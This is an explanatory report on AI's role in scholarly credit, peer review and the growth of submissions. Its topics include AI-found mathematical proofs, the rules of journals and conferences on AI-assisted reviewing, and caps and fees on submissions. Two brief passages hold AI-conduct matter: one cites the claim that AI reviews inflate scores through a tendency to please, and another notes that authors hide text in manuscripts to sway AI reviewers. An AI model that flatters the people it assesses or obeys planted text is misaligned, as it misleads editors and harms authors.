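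Mathematicians also disagree about how much credit a proof deserves before anyone understands it. On 11 September Tao (2026) announced a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. According to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026), the declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematics, and treats solving problems as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding.

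Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replies that some mathematicians have always valued understanding mainly as a means to solving problems, while others have valued solving problems mainly as a means to understanding. Gowers, a Fields medallist closer to the first group, did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong.

The dispute affects how to divide credit. On Gowers's view, finding the proof is an achievement in its own right. On the medallists' view, much of the work remains, and whoever turns 1,100 pages of code into an argument people can follow deserves a large share. Mathematics has generally rewarded the first proof far more than the clearest one, which made sense when finding a proof was usually the hard part and only people could do it.

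### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a paper that credits an internal Claude model with solving the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still have lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space while preserving sums and multiples, and it stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space (the standard kind) keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the one that contains only the zero point. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

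In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators of this kind on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. The new theorem contradicts two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo and one by Charles Neville, that each claimed to prove that Hilbert spaces allow no such operator.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what confirming a formal proof involves. The auditors rebuilt the proof on their own machine and ran it through three separately written kernels. They found no placeholders for missing steps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. They also unpacked the definitions to make sure that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not only Banach spaces. Finally, they deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the statement false, and the proof failed as it should.

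The paper's credit line openly identifies who found the construction. According to the audit, Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. ICMJE would probably count improving the presentation as editing, and checking someone else's proof is not conceiving it. So, like the generated paper, this one may have no eligible author, although people did check it carefully. Any of these researchers could serve as Schuklenk's guarantor.

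Journal review is pending. A journal that follows COPE's position cannot list Claude as the author, so either Anthropic will have to name human authors, who may not have earned the credit, or the journal will have to make an exception. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

### The Clay Institute's prize rules

Nobody applies for a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) bars direct submissions, so OpenAI's statement that it does not intend to claim the prize does not settle whether the institute will award one. A solution has to meet these conditions first:

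1. A qualifying outlet has published it, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it, which the institute may judge from independent articles, conferences and awards.
4. It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

If the institute thinks a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It may then award the prize to one person, divide it or award nothing.

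A company's website is not a qualifying outlet. But the institute can relax its conditions if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and Lean makes that advice much easier to give. Even if the institute counted the original releases as publication, the two years would end in September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for the Riemann hypothesis.

The Navier–Stokes proof solves the problem as written, because it establishes a version in the official description, but many experts have in mind the problem without an outside force. For most of the other problems, the rules allow a small award if a counterexample exploits a special case and the problem still stands after being reformulated. Navier–Stokes follows the standard procedure instead, so the institute may have to choose between awarding the full prize and awarding nothing.

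The prize rules cover attribution unusually well. The institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may name that work in the prize citation or include its author in the award, so credit can extend beyond the direct citations that worried Bachman. The day after the medallists' declaration, a mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since an AI cannot receive it.

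The wording makes this awkward, because including someone in an award suggests there is another winner. The rules refer to "one person" and to solvers "or their heirs", so the drafters plainly had human winners in mind, though a lawyer might argue that a company is a person too. But the institute has sole discretion to interpret and change its rules. If it cannot settle the attribution, it may award nothing, and it can reconsider two years after new information comes to light.

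On 10 September the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the excitement about Navier–Stokes and hoped that studying the proof would bring new human understanding. After the Riemann proof, its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided about the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, maintains that the principles behind the rules, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, "remain valid". Lean has dealt with correctness, but the institute expects reaching broad acceptance to be arduous.

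### Which rules coped

The Clay Institute's rules worked best, largely because they are slow. The institute does not have to name a winner while companies are still issuing statements, and a formal proof does not require it to decide sooner. It should still settle in advance what to do when no person found the solution, since that question may arise with every remaining prize problem.

The duty to cite earlier work did not need rewriting either. Nobody in these disputes, including OpenAI, argued that people who use an AI system may ignore earlier work. The sources were checked too late, by outsiders and only after the publicity. Companies could fix this by following the Leiden Declaration's advice before a release. The ordinary rules of priority also worked once the competing teams stated exactly what they had proved.

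The ban on AI authors did less, since neither company needed a journal to publish. Even where it applies, it leaves readers to guess how the discovery came about. A contribution statement can fill the gap if it covers work by machines as well as people. For the Navier–Stokes proof, one based on the published accounts might read:

> This proof is closely related to a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. [Names] at OpenAI chose the problem, directed groups of agents and passed ideas between them. They began after hearing a rumour that others had solved a Millennium problem. An internal OpenAI model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean. [Name] confirmed that the Lean statement matches the official problem.

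OpenAI's title page supplies none of the names in brackets.

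## Using AI to review other people's manuscripts

Few papers come with a proof that a computer can check, so editors still depend on reviewers to find mistakes. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, mentions surveys suggesting that a majority of reviewers now use AI in some form, often in tension with the guidance they have received.

### Three ways to use a chatbot

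A reviewer of the joint paper could ask a chatbot to polish a finished report, answer questions about the paper, or judge the paper and write the report.

Polishing the wording of a review is the least controversial use, particularly for reviewers who write in a second language. Problems begin when the reviewer's notes are thin. If the reviewer types "statistics look weak" and gets back three paragraphs about missing data, the substance of the criticism came from the machine. Mind Matters (2025) quotes two researchers on this. Dritjon Gruda, who studies organisational behaviour, accepts AI for rephrasing notes as long as it does not produce the whole review. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objects that having a model synthesise superficial notes "falls far, far short of writing an adequate peer review". Both could be right, depending on the quality of the notes.

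Questions about the paper are harder to classify. A reviewer who asks a chatbot what a statistical method assumes about missing data gets help understanding the analysis, but one who asks whether that assumption is reasonable in this study hands over part of the judgement. The chatbot may answer the second question even when asked only the first, and the reviewer can hardly forget the answer.

If the chatbot writes the whole assessment, the editor receives an expert's signed report with none of the expert's thinking in it. Paul Albert, the journal editor on the August 2026 panel, asked, somewhat facetiously, why a journal would need a nominal reviewer if its editor could generate the same report directly (recorded in Yan and colleagues).

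### Confidentiality and delegation

There are two objections to this. The first is that the manuscript does not belong to the reviewer. ICMJE calls submitted manuscripts the authors' "private, confidential property" and warns that premature disclosure may harm the authors. Albert compared uploading a manuscript to a chatbot with giving it to a colleague the journal had not approved. If a reviewer uploads a paper, its authors may worry, as Buckmaster did, that the developer will benefit from it, but unlike him they never chose to share it.

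The risk to confidentiality depends on the tool. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the manuscript anywhere, and a business account is generally safer than a personal one. Even using AI only to polish the review can leak confidential material, because a good review usually restates the paper's unpublished findings.

The other objection is that the editor chose the reviewer for their judgement, so a machine-written report is not what the editor asked for, even if the manuscript never left the reviewer's laptop.

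If the publisher runs the tool, it can ask authors for permission when they submit and control where the text goes. That deals with most of the confidentiality objection, though the publisher may still send papers to an outside company. The delegation objection remains, because a secure system's assessments may still be poor, and nobody may have thought about them.

### What the rules allow

The table compares the rules of ICMJE, the publisher Wiley, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). NIH reviewers assess grant applications rather than manuscripts, but they face the same choices about using AI.

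| Rules | Polishing a report | Asking AI about the submission | Having AI assess the submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | If the journal's policy allows it or the journal agrees | The same, and the tool must keep the text confidential unless the reviewer has permission | No outright ban, but the reviewer must check the output |
| Wiley | Yes, including organising the reviewer's own thoughts | No uploading | No |
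| NIH | No | No | No |
| ICML Policy A | Spelling and grammar checkers only | No | No |
| ICML Policy B | Yes | Yes, if the tool does not train on the text and limits how long it is kept | No |

ICMJE also tells reviewers to disclose any use of AI, in *Use of AI by Reviewers*. ICMJE is inconsistent about who can authorise uploading a manuscript to a tool that may not be secure. The section for reviewers refers to the journal's permission, but *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* requires the authors' permission. A journal could satisfy both by asking authors for permission at submission.

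The NIH ban is the simplest. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers to put any content from an application, or from a critique of one, into an online generative AI tool. Reviewers sign an agreement to comply, and those who need these tools for accessibility can request an exception. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban. The 2023 notice justifies it mainly on grounds of confidentiality, since reviewers cannot know where the text will end up. A secure system run by NIH would largely remove that concern, and the agency would then have to decide whether reviewers may delegate their work to AI.

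ICML ran two policies at once after surveys showed that its community was divided. Authors stated whether they required Policy A, which meant an AI-free review, or would allow Policy B, and reviewers stated which they preferred. Reviewers who were also authors could not demand an AI-free review for their own paper while refusing to give one to others. Under Policy B, reviewers could ask AI about background concepts and use it to look for related work, but could not ask it for a summary, a list of weaknesses or questions for the authors. The organisers also reserved the right to randomise some assignments and compare the scores, which could eventually show whether the choice of policy affects them. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee decisions, could not use generative AI at all.

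### How many reviewers delegate

Pangram, whose detector NeurIPS used, also analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its estimate depends on the detector's accuracy. It reported that the detector never confused fully human with fully AI-generated text in a control test on reviews from 2022.

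Not all of these reviews broke the rules, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), fully AI-generated reviews were longer and gave papers an average score of 4.4, against 4.1 for human-written ones. Pangram attributed the higher scores to chatbots' tendency to please. But reviewers who delegate to AI may also be more lenient or too busy to look for faults, so the difference does not prove that the software inflated the scores.

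ICML provides firmer evidence because its Policy A reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs. In March 2026 the organisers announced that 506 of these reviewers had used them anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers did not use generic AI-text detectors and that a person checked every case. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless users, so the true number was probably higher.

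ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of theirs. It also rejected 497 papers by 398 of the reviewers who broke the rule, who had agreed to review in return for having their own work considered. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were judging a broken promise, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The penalty is a strong deterrent, but it also punishes co-authors who had nothing to do with the review, much as arXiv's ban does.

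Journals would struggle to copy it because their reviewers are volunteers who often have no paper under consideration. Yulin Hswen of JAMA told the panel that suspected AI use is hard to prove, and hard to act on when qualified reviewers are scarce. Delegating reviews to AI also tempts dishonest authors, and some have hidden text in their manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

### AI feedback on reviewers' reports

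A conference can also use AI to improve a reviewer's report without asking it to judge the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this approach covering nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private comments about vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore these comments.

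One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table that already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of them. The pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% does not measure the trial's average effect. Papers in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial provides good evidence that AI can prompt some reviewers to write clearer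 reports, but little evidence that clearer reports changed which papers were accepted.

### AI reviews beside human ones

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper that reached full review at its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It checked the argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. Each paper also received at least two human reviews, and the AI review contained no score or recommendation. OpenAI donated the computing credits, so the manuscripts presumably passed through its servers.

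Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members, receiving 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that nobody had considered (0.61). Respondents rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors, and offering wrong or unhelpful suggestions. The most frequent complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

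The survey results are probably somewhat biased in favour of the AI reviews. Participation was voluntary, everyone knew which review was which, and only the human reviewers gave scores. Authors with low scores had reason to resent the human reviewers but not the AI, which may be why authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Among committee members, about 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

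A second test relied less on opinion. The team used one LLM to plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and another to judge whether a review caught each one. The full system caught 64%, against 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of those concerning significance, which fits the complaint in the survey.

### Newer comparisons

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Some criticisms came from human reviewers and others from three AI systems, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three systems outscored the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence, and they raised a distinct 26% of issues that no human had raised. But they repeated one another far more than the human reviewers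 did. The study describes AI reviewers as complements to human ones. The models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

In a November test reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. An editor who wants an AI check would therefore do better to run several systems than to look for the best one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the papers. This is worrying for the joint paper, because a reviewer most needs to notice if the authors have left out how many analyses they tried.

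Litvak did not measure false positives. A system that raised 300 objections to every paper might catch most of the planted errors and still be useless to an editor, who would have to check every objection.

Results also depend on which model a reviewer uses and how. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 145 errors inserted into 55 conference submissions. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when one sentence in the prompt asked for verification. When they received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. A reviewer who runs a small model at home to protect confidentiality may therefore get a much worse review.

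Given this evidence, ICML's Policy B seems odd because it bans reviewers from asking AI for a paper's weaknesses, though finding technical errors is what AI reviewers do best. A better rule might require reviewers to write their own assessment first, then let them run an AI error check on a secure system and verify anything it finds. Albert was receptive to AI help in that order. This would keep the AI's opinion from shaping the reviewer's first reading, and the reviewer would still have to understand every criticism in the report.

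### Whether review should stay human

In *AI, peer review and the human activity of science* (Nature, 2025), which *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* cites, Bergstrom and Joseph Bak-Coleman argue that something important is lost when researchers cede their scientific judgement to machines. In their view, review is not only for accuracy but also for researchers to decide together what is convincing and what matters, and reviewers work out their opinions partly by writing them down. A machine could produce an excellent report without either of these happening.

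The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) warns of a monoculture in which the biases of a few models shape what kinds of research get published. The overlap among AI reviewers in the Nature-family study gives that worry some support. Hswen asked whether reviewers who rely on AI would lose the expertise they need to notice its mistakes.

The argument for allowing AI review starts with the shortcomings of human review. *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026) describes authors who wait months, then receive one review of three sentences and another that seems to be about a different paper. Thakkar and colleagues cite a survey of 11,800 researchers in which only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they receive, and a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. Isaac Kohane, in *A Singular Disruption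 of Scientific Publishing*, predicts that AI will soon write higher-quality reviews than many people do.

A careless human review has none of the virtues that Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman want to protect, because nobody deliberated over it and its writer learned nothing. An author would be better off with a good AI review, which the Nature-family study suggests current systems can supply. But this does not justify replacing careful reviewers, and editors rarely know in advance which reviewers will be careful. Adding a labelled AI review, as AAAI did, helps whether or not the human reviewers are careful. It will do harm if they respond by putting in less effort, a risk that evidence from a single conference cannot rule out.

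The argument that peer review should remain a human activity is strongest when reviewers judge whether a question was worth asking. It is weakest for checking arithmetic, since few people would feel that science had lost something if software found a wrong denominator in a table.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Editors decide whether to publish a paper, so they are responsible for that decision however reviewers use AI. But reviewers' use of AI affects who can explain the advice behind the decision. A reviewer who used AI only to polish a report or understand a method can explain each criticism and is responsible for any that are wrong, even if the AI misled them, just as they would be if they had misread a textbook.

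A reviewer who secretly has AI write the report is still formally responsible for it. ICML holds reviewers responsible for the full content of their reviews, including anything a model invented. But this reviewer, much like the person who submitted the generated paper, has vouched for something they did not examine. If the report wrongly leads to the joint paper's rejection, its authors usually don't know who the reviewer was and can only appeal to an editor who believes an expert wrote the report.

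A conference or publisher that supplies an AI review should be responsible for the review's mistakes, since it chose the system and wrote the instructions. Authors should also have a chance to reply before the decision. At AAAI, authors whose papers passed the first phase could respond to the AI review, but those rejected in that phase could not, even though the committee had already seen the review.

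If an AI system replaced the reviewers, only the editor and publisher would remain accountable. ICMJE already lets editors decide without outside review, so this would break no rule of authorship or responsibility. The journal would have to tell authors that no outside expert had read the paper, and could not honestly call the paper peer-reviewed.

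## Handling more submissions than reviewers can read

Much of the pressure to use AI reviewers comes from a shortage of human ones. Journals and conferences rarely pay reviewers, and *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) calls the result a tragedy of the commons. Researchers earn tenure and promotion by publishing and gain almost nothing by reviewing, so each has good reason to submit papers and little reason to review other people's.

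### Counting papers and reviewers

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, as Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report. Journals have the same problem. Submissions to the management journal Organization Science have risen 42% since ChatGPT came out, and Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, notes that Learning, Media and Technology expects over 2,000 this year.

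The number of reviewers a conference needs is the number of submissions times the reviews per paper, divided by the reviews each person can write. The table assumes that each person writes four reviews and that each ICML or NeurIPS paper receives three.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviews per paper | Reviews | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 3.9 | 76,139 | 19,000 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 3 | 74,000 | 18,500 |
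| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 3 | 92,000 | 23,000 |
| ICLR 2027, if it receives 60,000 | 60,000 | 3.9 | 234,000 | 58,500 |

ICLR (2026) had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 4.2 reviews each on average. Arbuzov and colleagues expect more than 60,000 submissions for 2027, so the same reviewers would have to write 13 reviews each. At the two hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assume, that is 26 hours of unpaid work for one conference, and many of the same people review for the other two.

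Conferences have many more authors they could recruit as reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports 76,159 authors at ICML 2026 but only 17,886 reviewers. Many of the authors who don't review are beginners, though, and may not recognise a flawed experiment. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) quotes the chairs of CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, who described a "collapse in reviewer recruitment" and introduced a new desk-rejection policy.

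### How much of the growth comes from AI

Scientific publishing was growing before chatbots, by about 47% between 2016 and 2022 according to *Reimagining Peer Review Process*. ICLR says that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that ICLR's totals do not show that automation caused the rise.

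arXiv's figures allow a rough estimate. Submissions grew by about 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024. At that rate arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did. I would not credit AI with all of the excess, because money and students have also poured into machine learning, but nothing else seems likely to explain most of it.

Kusumegi and colleagues compared individual researchers' output before and after they adopted LLMs with the output of similar researchers who had not adopted them. They dated each person's adoption from the first preprint their detector flagged. They found that output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. The method probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. A researcher has to post a paper to count as an adopter, so the adoption date will tend to fall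 at the start of a productive spell. The comparison group reduces this bias but cannot remove it.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all of Organization Science's 42% rise in submissions to AI-generated writing. *Easy is Overrated* (Newport) reports that the journal accepted 3.2% of papers with a lot of AI writing and 12% of papers with little. It therefore handles about 31 papers with a lot of AI writing for each one it accepts, compared with about eight for papers with little. The editors did not know how much AI the authors had used, although they may have recognised the style. The gap doesn't prove that AI made the papers worse, since authors with weak results or little time may rely on it more.

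Kusumegi and colleagues found that polish no longer goes with merit, but Gartenberg and colleagues rated the AI-generated writing lower in quality, so bad prose may still be a useful warning. It will be less useful as models improve. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Matthew Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions for two academic roundtables last year. He found only one that was pure AI slop, but saw signs of AI drafting in many others.

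### A machine-written paper that passed review

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether an AI-generated paper could pass peer review. Its system, the AI Scientist, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and drafts the paper. The researchers gave it a broad topic, picked three of the papers it produced and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to an ICLR workshop on unexpected and negative results. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

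One of the three papers reported that a method for training neural networks had not helped. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as arranged with the organisers beforehand, because the field had not decided whether AI-generated papers belonged in the record.

The result was less impressive than it sounded, because people chose which papers to send, two of the three failed, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Sakana said that none of the papers met the main conference's standard and that the system had made citation errors. But the company had estimated that a paper from the 2024 version cost under $15 to produce. Three careful reviews take about six hours of expert time, so a workshop that received 400 such papers instead of three could not have read them all.

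AI systems then produced stronger results. In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that a paper by its system, Zochi, had been accepted to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Nature published a paper on the AI Scientist in 2026. ICLR tells first-time submitters that a typical paper involves more work than any current AI agent can do autonomously. That claim looks doubtful after this autumn's AI results in mathematics.

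*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that someone could get more real papers accepted by submitting worthless generated ones. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of 10,000 submissions. If someone adds 2,000 such papers and the conference keeps its acceptance rate, it will accept 3,000 papers instead of 2,500, and the extra 500 places will go to real papers that would otherwise have been rejected. A conference can avoid this by deciding how many papers to accept regardless of how many it receives.

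### Caps

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, after finding that some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Most investigators never came near six, so the limit doesn't affect them. It hurts people in demand as collaborators, because a joint application counts toward the limit of every principal investigator on it.

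ICLR will limit each author to 20 papers in 2027. Fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number in 2026. The organisers say they could have defended a much lower limit, but junior researchers cannot always control which papers their supervisors join. A second rule allows each author only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers, and about 40% of those came from authors with several such papers, so the rule would have affected at most 8% of submissions.

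In a simulation of these limits by Arbuzov and colleagues, the one-paper rule saves about 4% of reviewing hours, and the newest authors, who are 29% of the pool, lead 76% of the papers it blocks. A much stricter cap of two papers for each lead author saves 24% but loses about 6% of the best papers. The simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. That seems not to hold for the papers in question, since ICLR reports that it desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. The rule is therefore probably better at removing weak papers than in the simulation, but it still saves little time.

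arXiv does not send papers to reviewers, but its moderators have to look at them. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking literature surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Moderators were receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to a report on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The rule is cheap to enforce, because a moderator need only see proof of acceptance. Its cost falls on people with an argument to make quickly, who must now wait months for a journal. From January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports.

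Then on 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including papers that moderators reject. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), perhaps partly because the limit applies to the person who uploads the paper. Large groups can therefore take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. One month is too short to judge the cap, but the cap probably does more to stop individual spammers than to reduce total submissions.

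Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. This is true, and arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. But the objection is weaker because authors can post a third paper elsewhere.

### Making authors pay, in money or in reviews

A fee could discourage careless submissions without limiting how many papers anyone submits. Economics journals have charged for submission for decades. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence set a fee of $100 per paper for 2026, with an exemption for papers whose authors had no other submission there. The exemption protects most beginners. Without it, the fee would be a serious obstacle for a researcher in a poor country, though trivial for a large laboratory. If reviewing a paper takes six hours, $100 would pay about $17 an hour, so a fee of this size works better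 as a deterrent than as wages.

Asking authors to review ties the number of reviewers to the number of papers. From October 2026, each submission to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's conferences, must name a qualified person to serve as a reviewer or chair. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining review capacity. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record.

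Requiring submissions to come with a qualified reviewer puts newcomers at a disadvantage. ACL considered exempting one paper per newcomer but decided it could not, because most people submitting papers without a qualified reviewer were submitting only one. It has broadened its reviewer qualifications and plans to match beginners with mentors. Authors may also nominate someone outside the team, who must vouch for the work. That is better than ICLR's arrangement, which ICLR admits gives qualified reviewers an incentive to accept "gift authorships" on papers they did not help write. But a student without connections may still struggle to find someone to nominate.

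People compelled to review may also do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues report that 398 of the 506 people ICML caught using LLMs against its rules were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. But nobody can tell whether compulsion made cheating more likely without knowing how many of the other reviewers were under the same obligation.

### Separate venues and shorter reviews

AI-generated work could also go to venues of its own, such as Agents4Science. This would spare volunteer reviewers who don't want to read it, but only if submitters disclose that AI generated it. Someone who wants a publication for their CV has no reason to choose a less prestigious venue when an ordinary one might accept the paper. Separate venues are more useful for learning how to evaluate such work than for reducing the load on reviewers elsewhere.

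Arbuzov and colleagues would keep a single venue but change how it reviews papers. An AI check would screen out the roughest fifth. One author from each submission would then help rank the other submissions from short summaries, and only the top 30% or so would get three full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours per paper instead of six and improves selection. The simulation assumes that ranking a summary is about as reliable as a full review, which hasn't been tested. Papers cut early would get no written comments. A conference could test the proposal by running both systems on the same few hundred papers.

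### Judging by origin or by merit

Some reviewers are acting without waiting for conferences to decide. The *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, which Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University and Auyon Siddiq of UCLA published in September 2026, is a pledge to decline invitations to review papers whose prose appears to be mainly AI-generated. Hullman and Siddiq argue that a reviewer normally assumes the authors chose their claims deliberately and will defend them. Heavily AI-written prose weakens that assumption, and volunteers may spend their time on papers that raise less doubt.

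They want to push journals to establish that authors are accountable before sending papers out for review, and the tests of understanding that Payan and colleagues proposed might help with this. They do not present AI prose as proof that the authors were uninvolved, or as grounds for rejection.

In December, Munger (2026) argued in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* that editors should take responsibility for turning such papers away. Within two months, Munger had received three review requests for papers that seemed largely AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors declined to act, and some said their publisher would not let them enforce the rule. Munger estimates that sending a paper through review takes an editor about 20 times as long as rejecting it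 without review, and concludes that editors should reject badly written papers at once, without having to mention AI.

The two proposals overlap. Munger is also less willing to review for journals that pass such papers on to reviewers, and thinks it plausible that journals should run every article through a detector in the short run. The proposals differ most over a good paper in recognisably AI-written prose. Munger's special issue of the Journal of Quantitative Description permits AI at every stage if the authors verify the output and it is good, whereas a reviewer who follows the pledge would decline to review the same paper.

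The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers the best argument for considering whether a text came from a human or an AI. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he argues that if a text came from a human expert, that is evidence that its view is worth thinking about. Readers need such evidence because judging merit takes time, and they have to choose what to read before they know how good it is. But an expert who has checked an AI's draft and put their name to it supplies some of the same evidence. Peter Singer, in an essay reposted in Your Democracy's *why reject the best?*, asks what a journal would lose by publishing a rigorous article whose author had disclosed that it came from an AI.

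Reviewers can also easily misjudge whether AI wrote a paper. They often see only the abstract when they decide whether to accept an invitation, and authors who write in a second language are particularly likely to have had AI polish it. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), readers already use suspected AI as an excuse to dismiss work they dislike. Judging prose is also biased against these authors, but they can improve their prose, including with AI. In APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, an editor at a psychology journal says they would accept a manuscript in AI style if its ideas were truly original.

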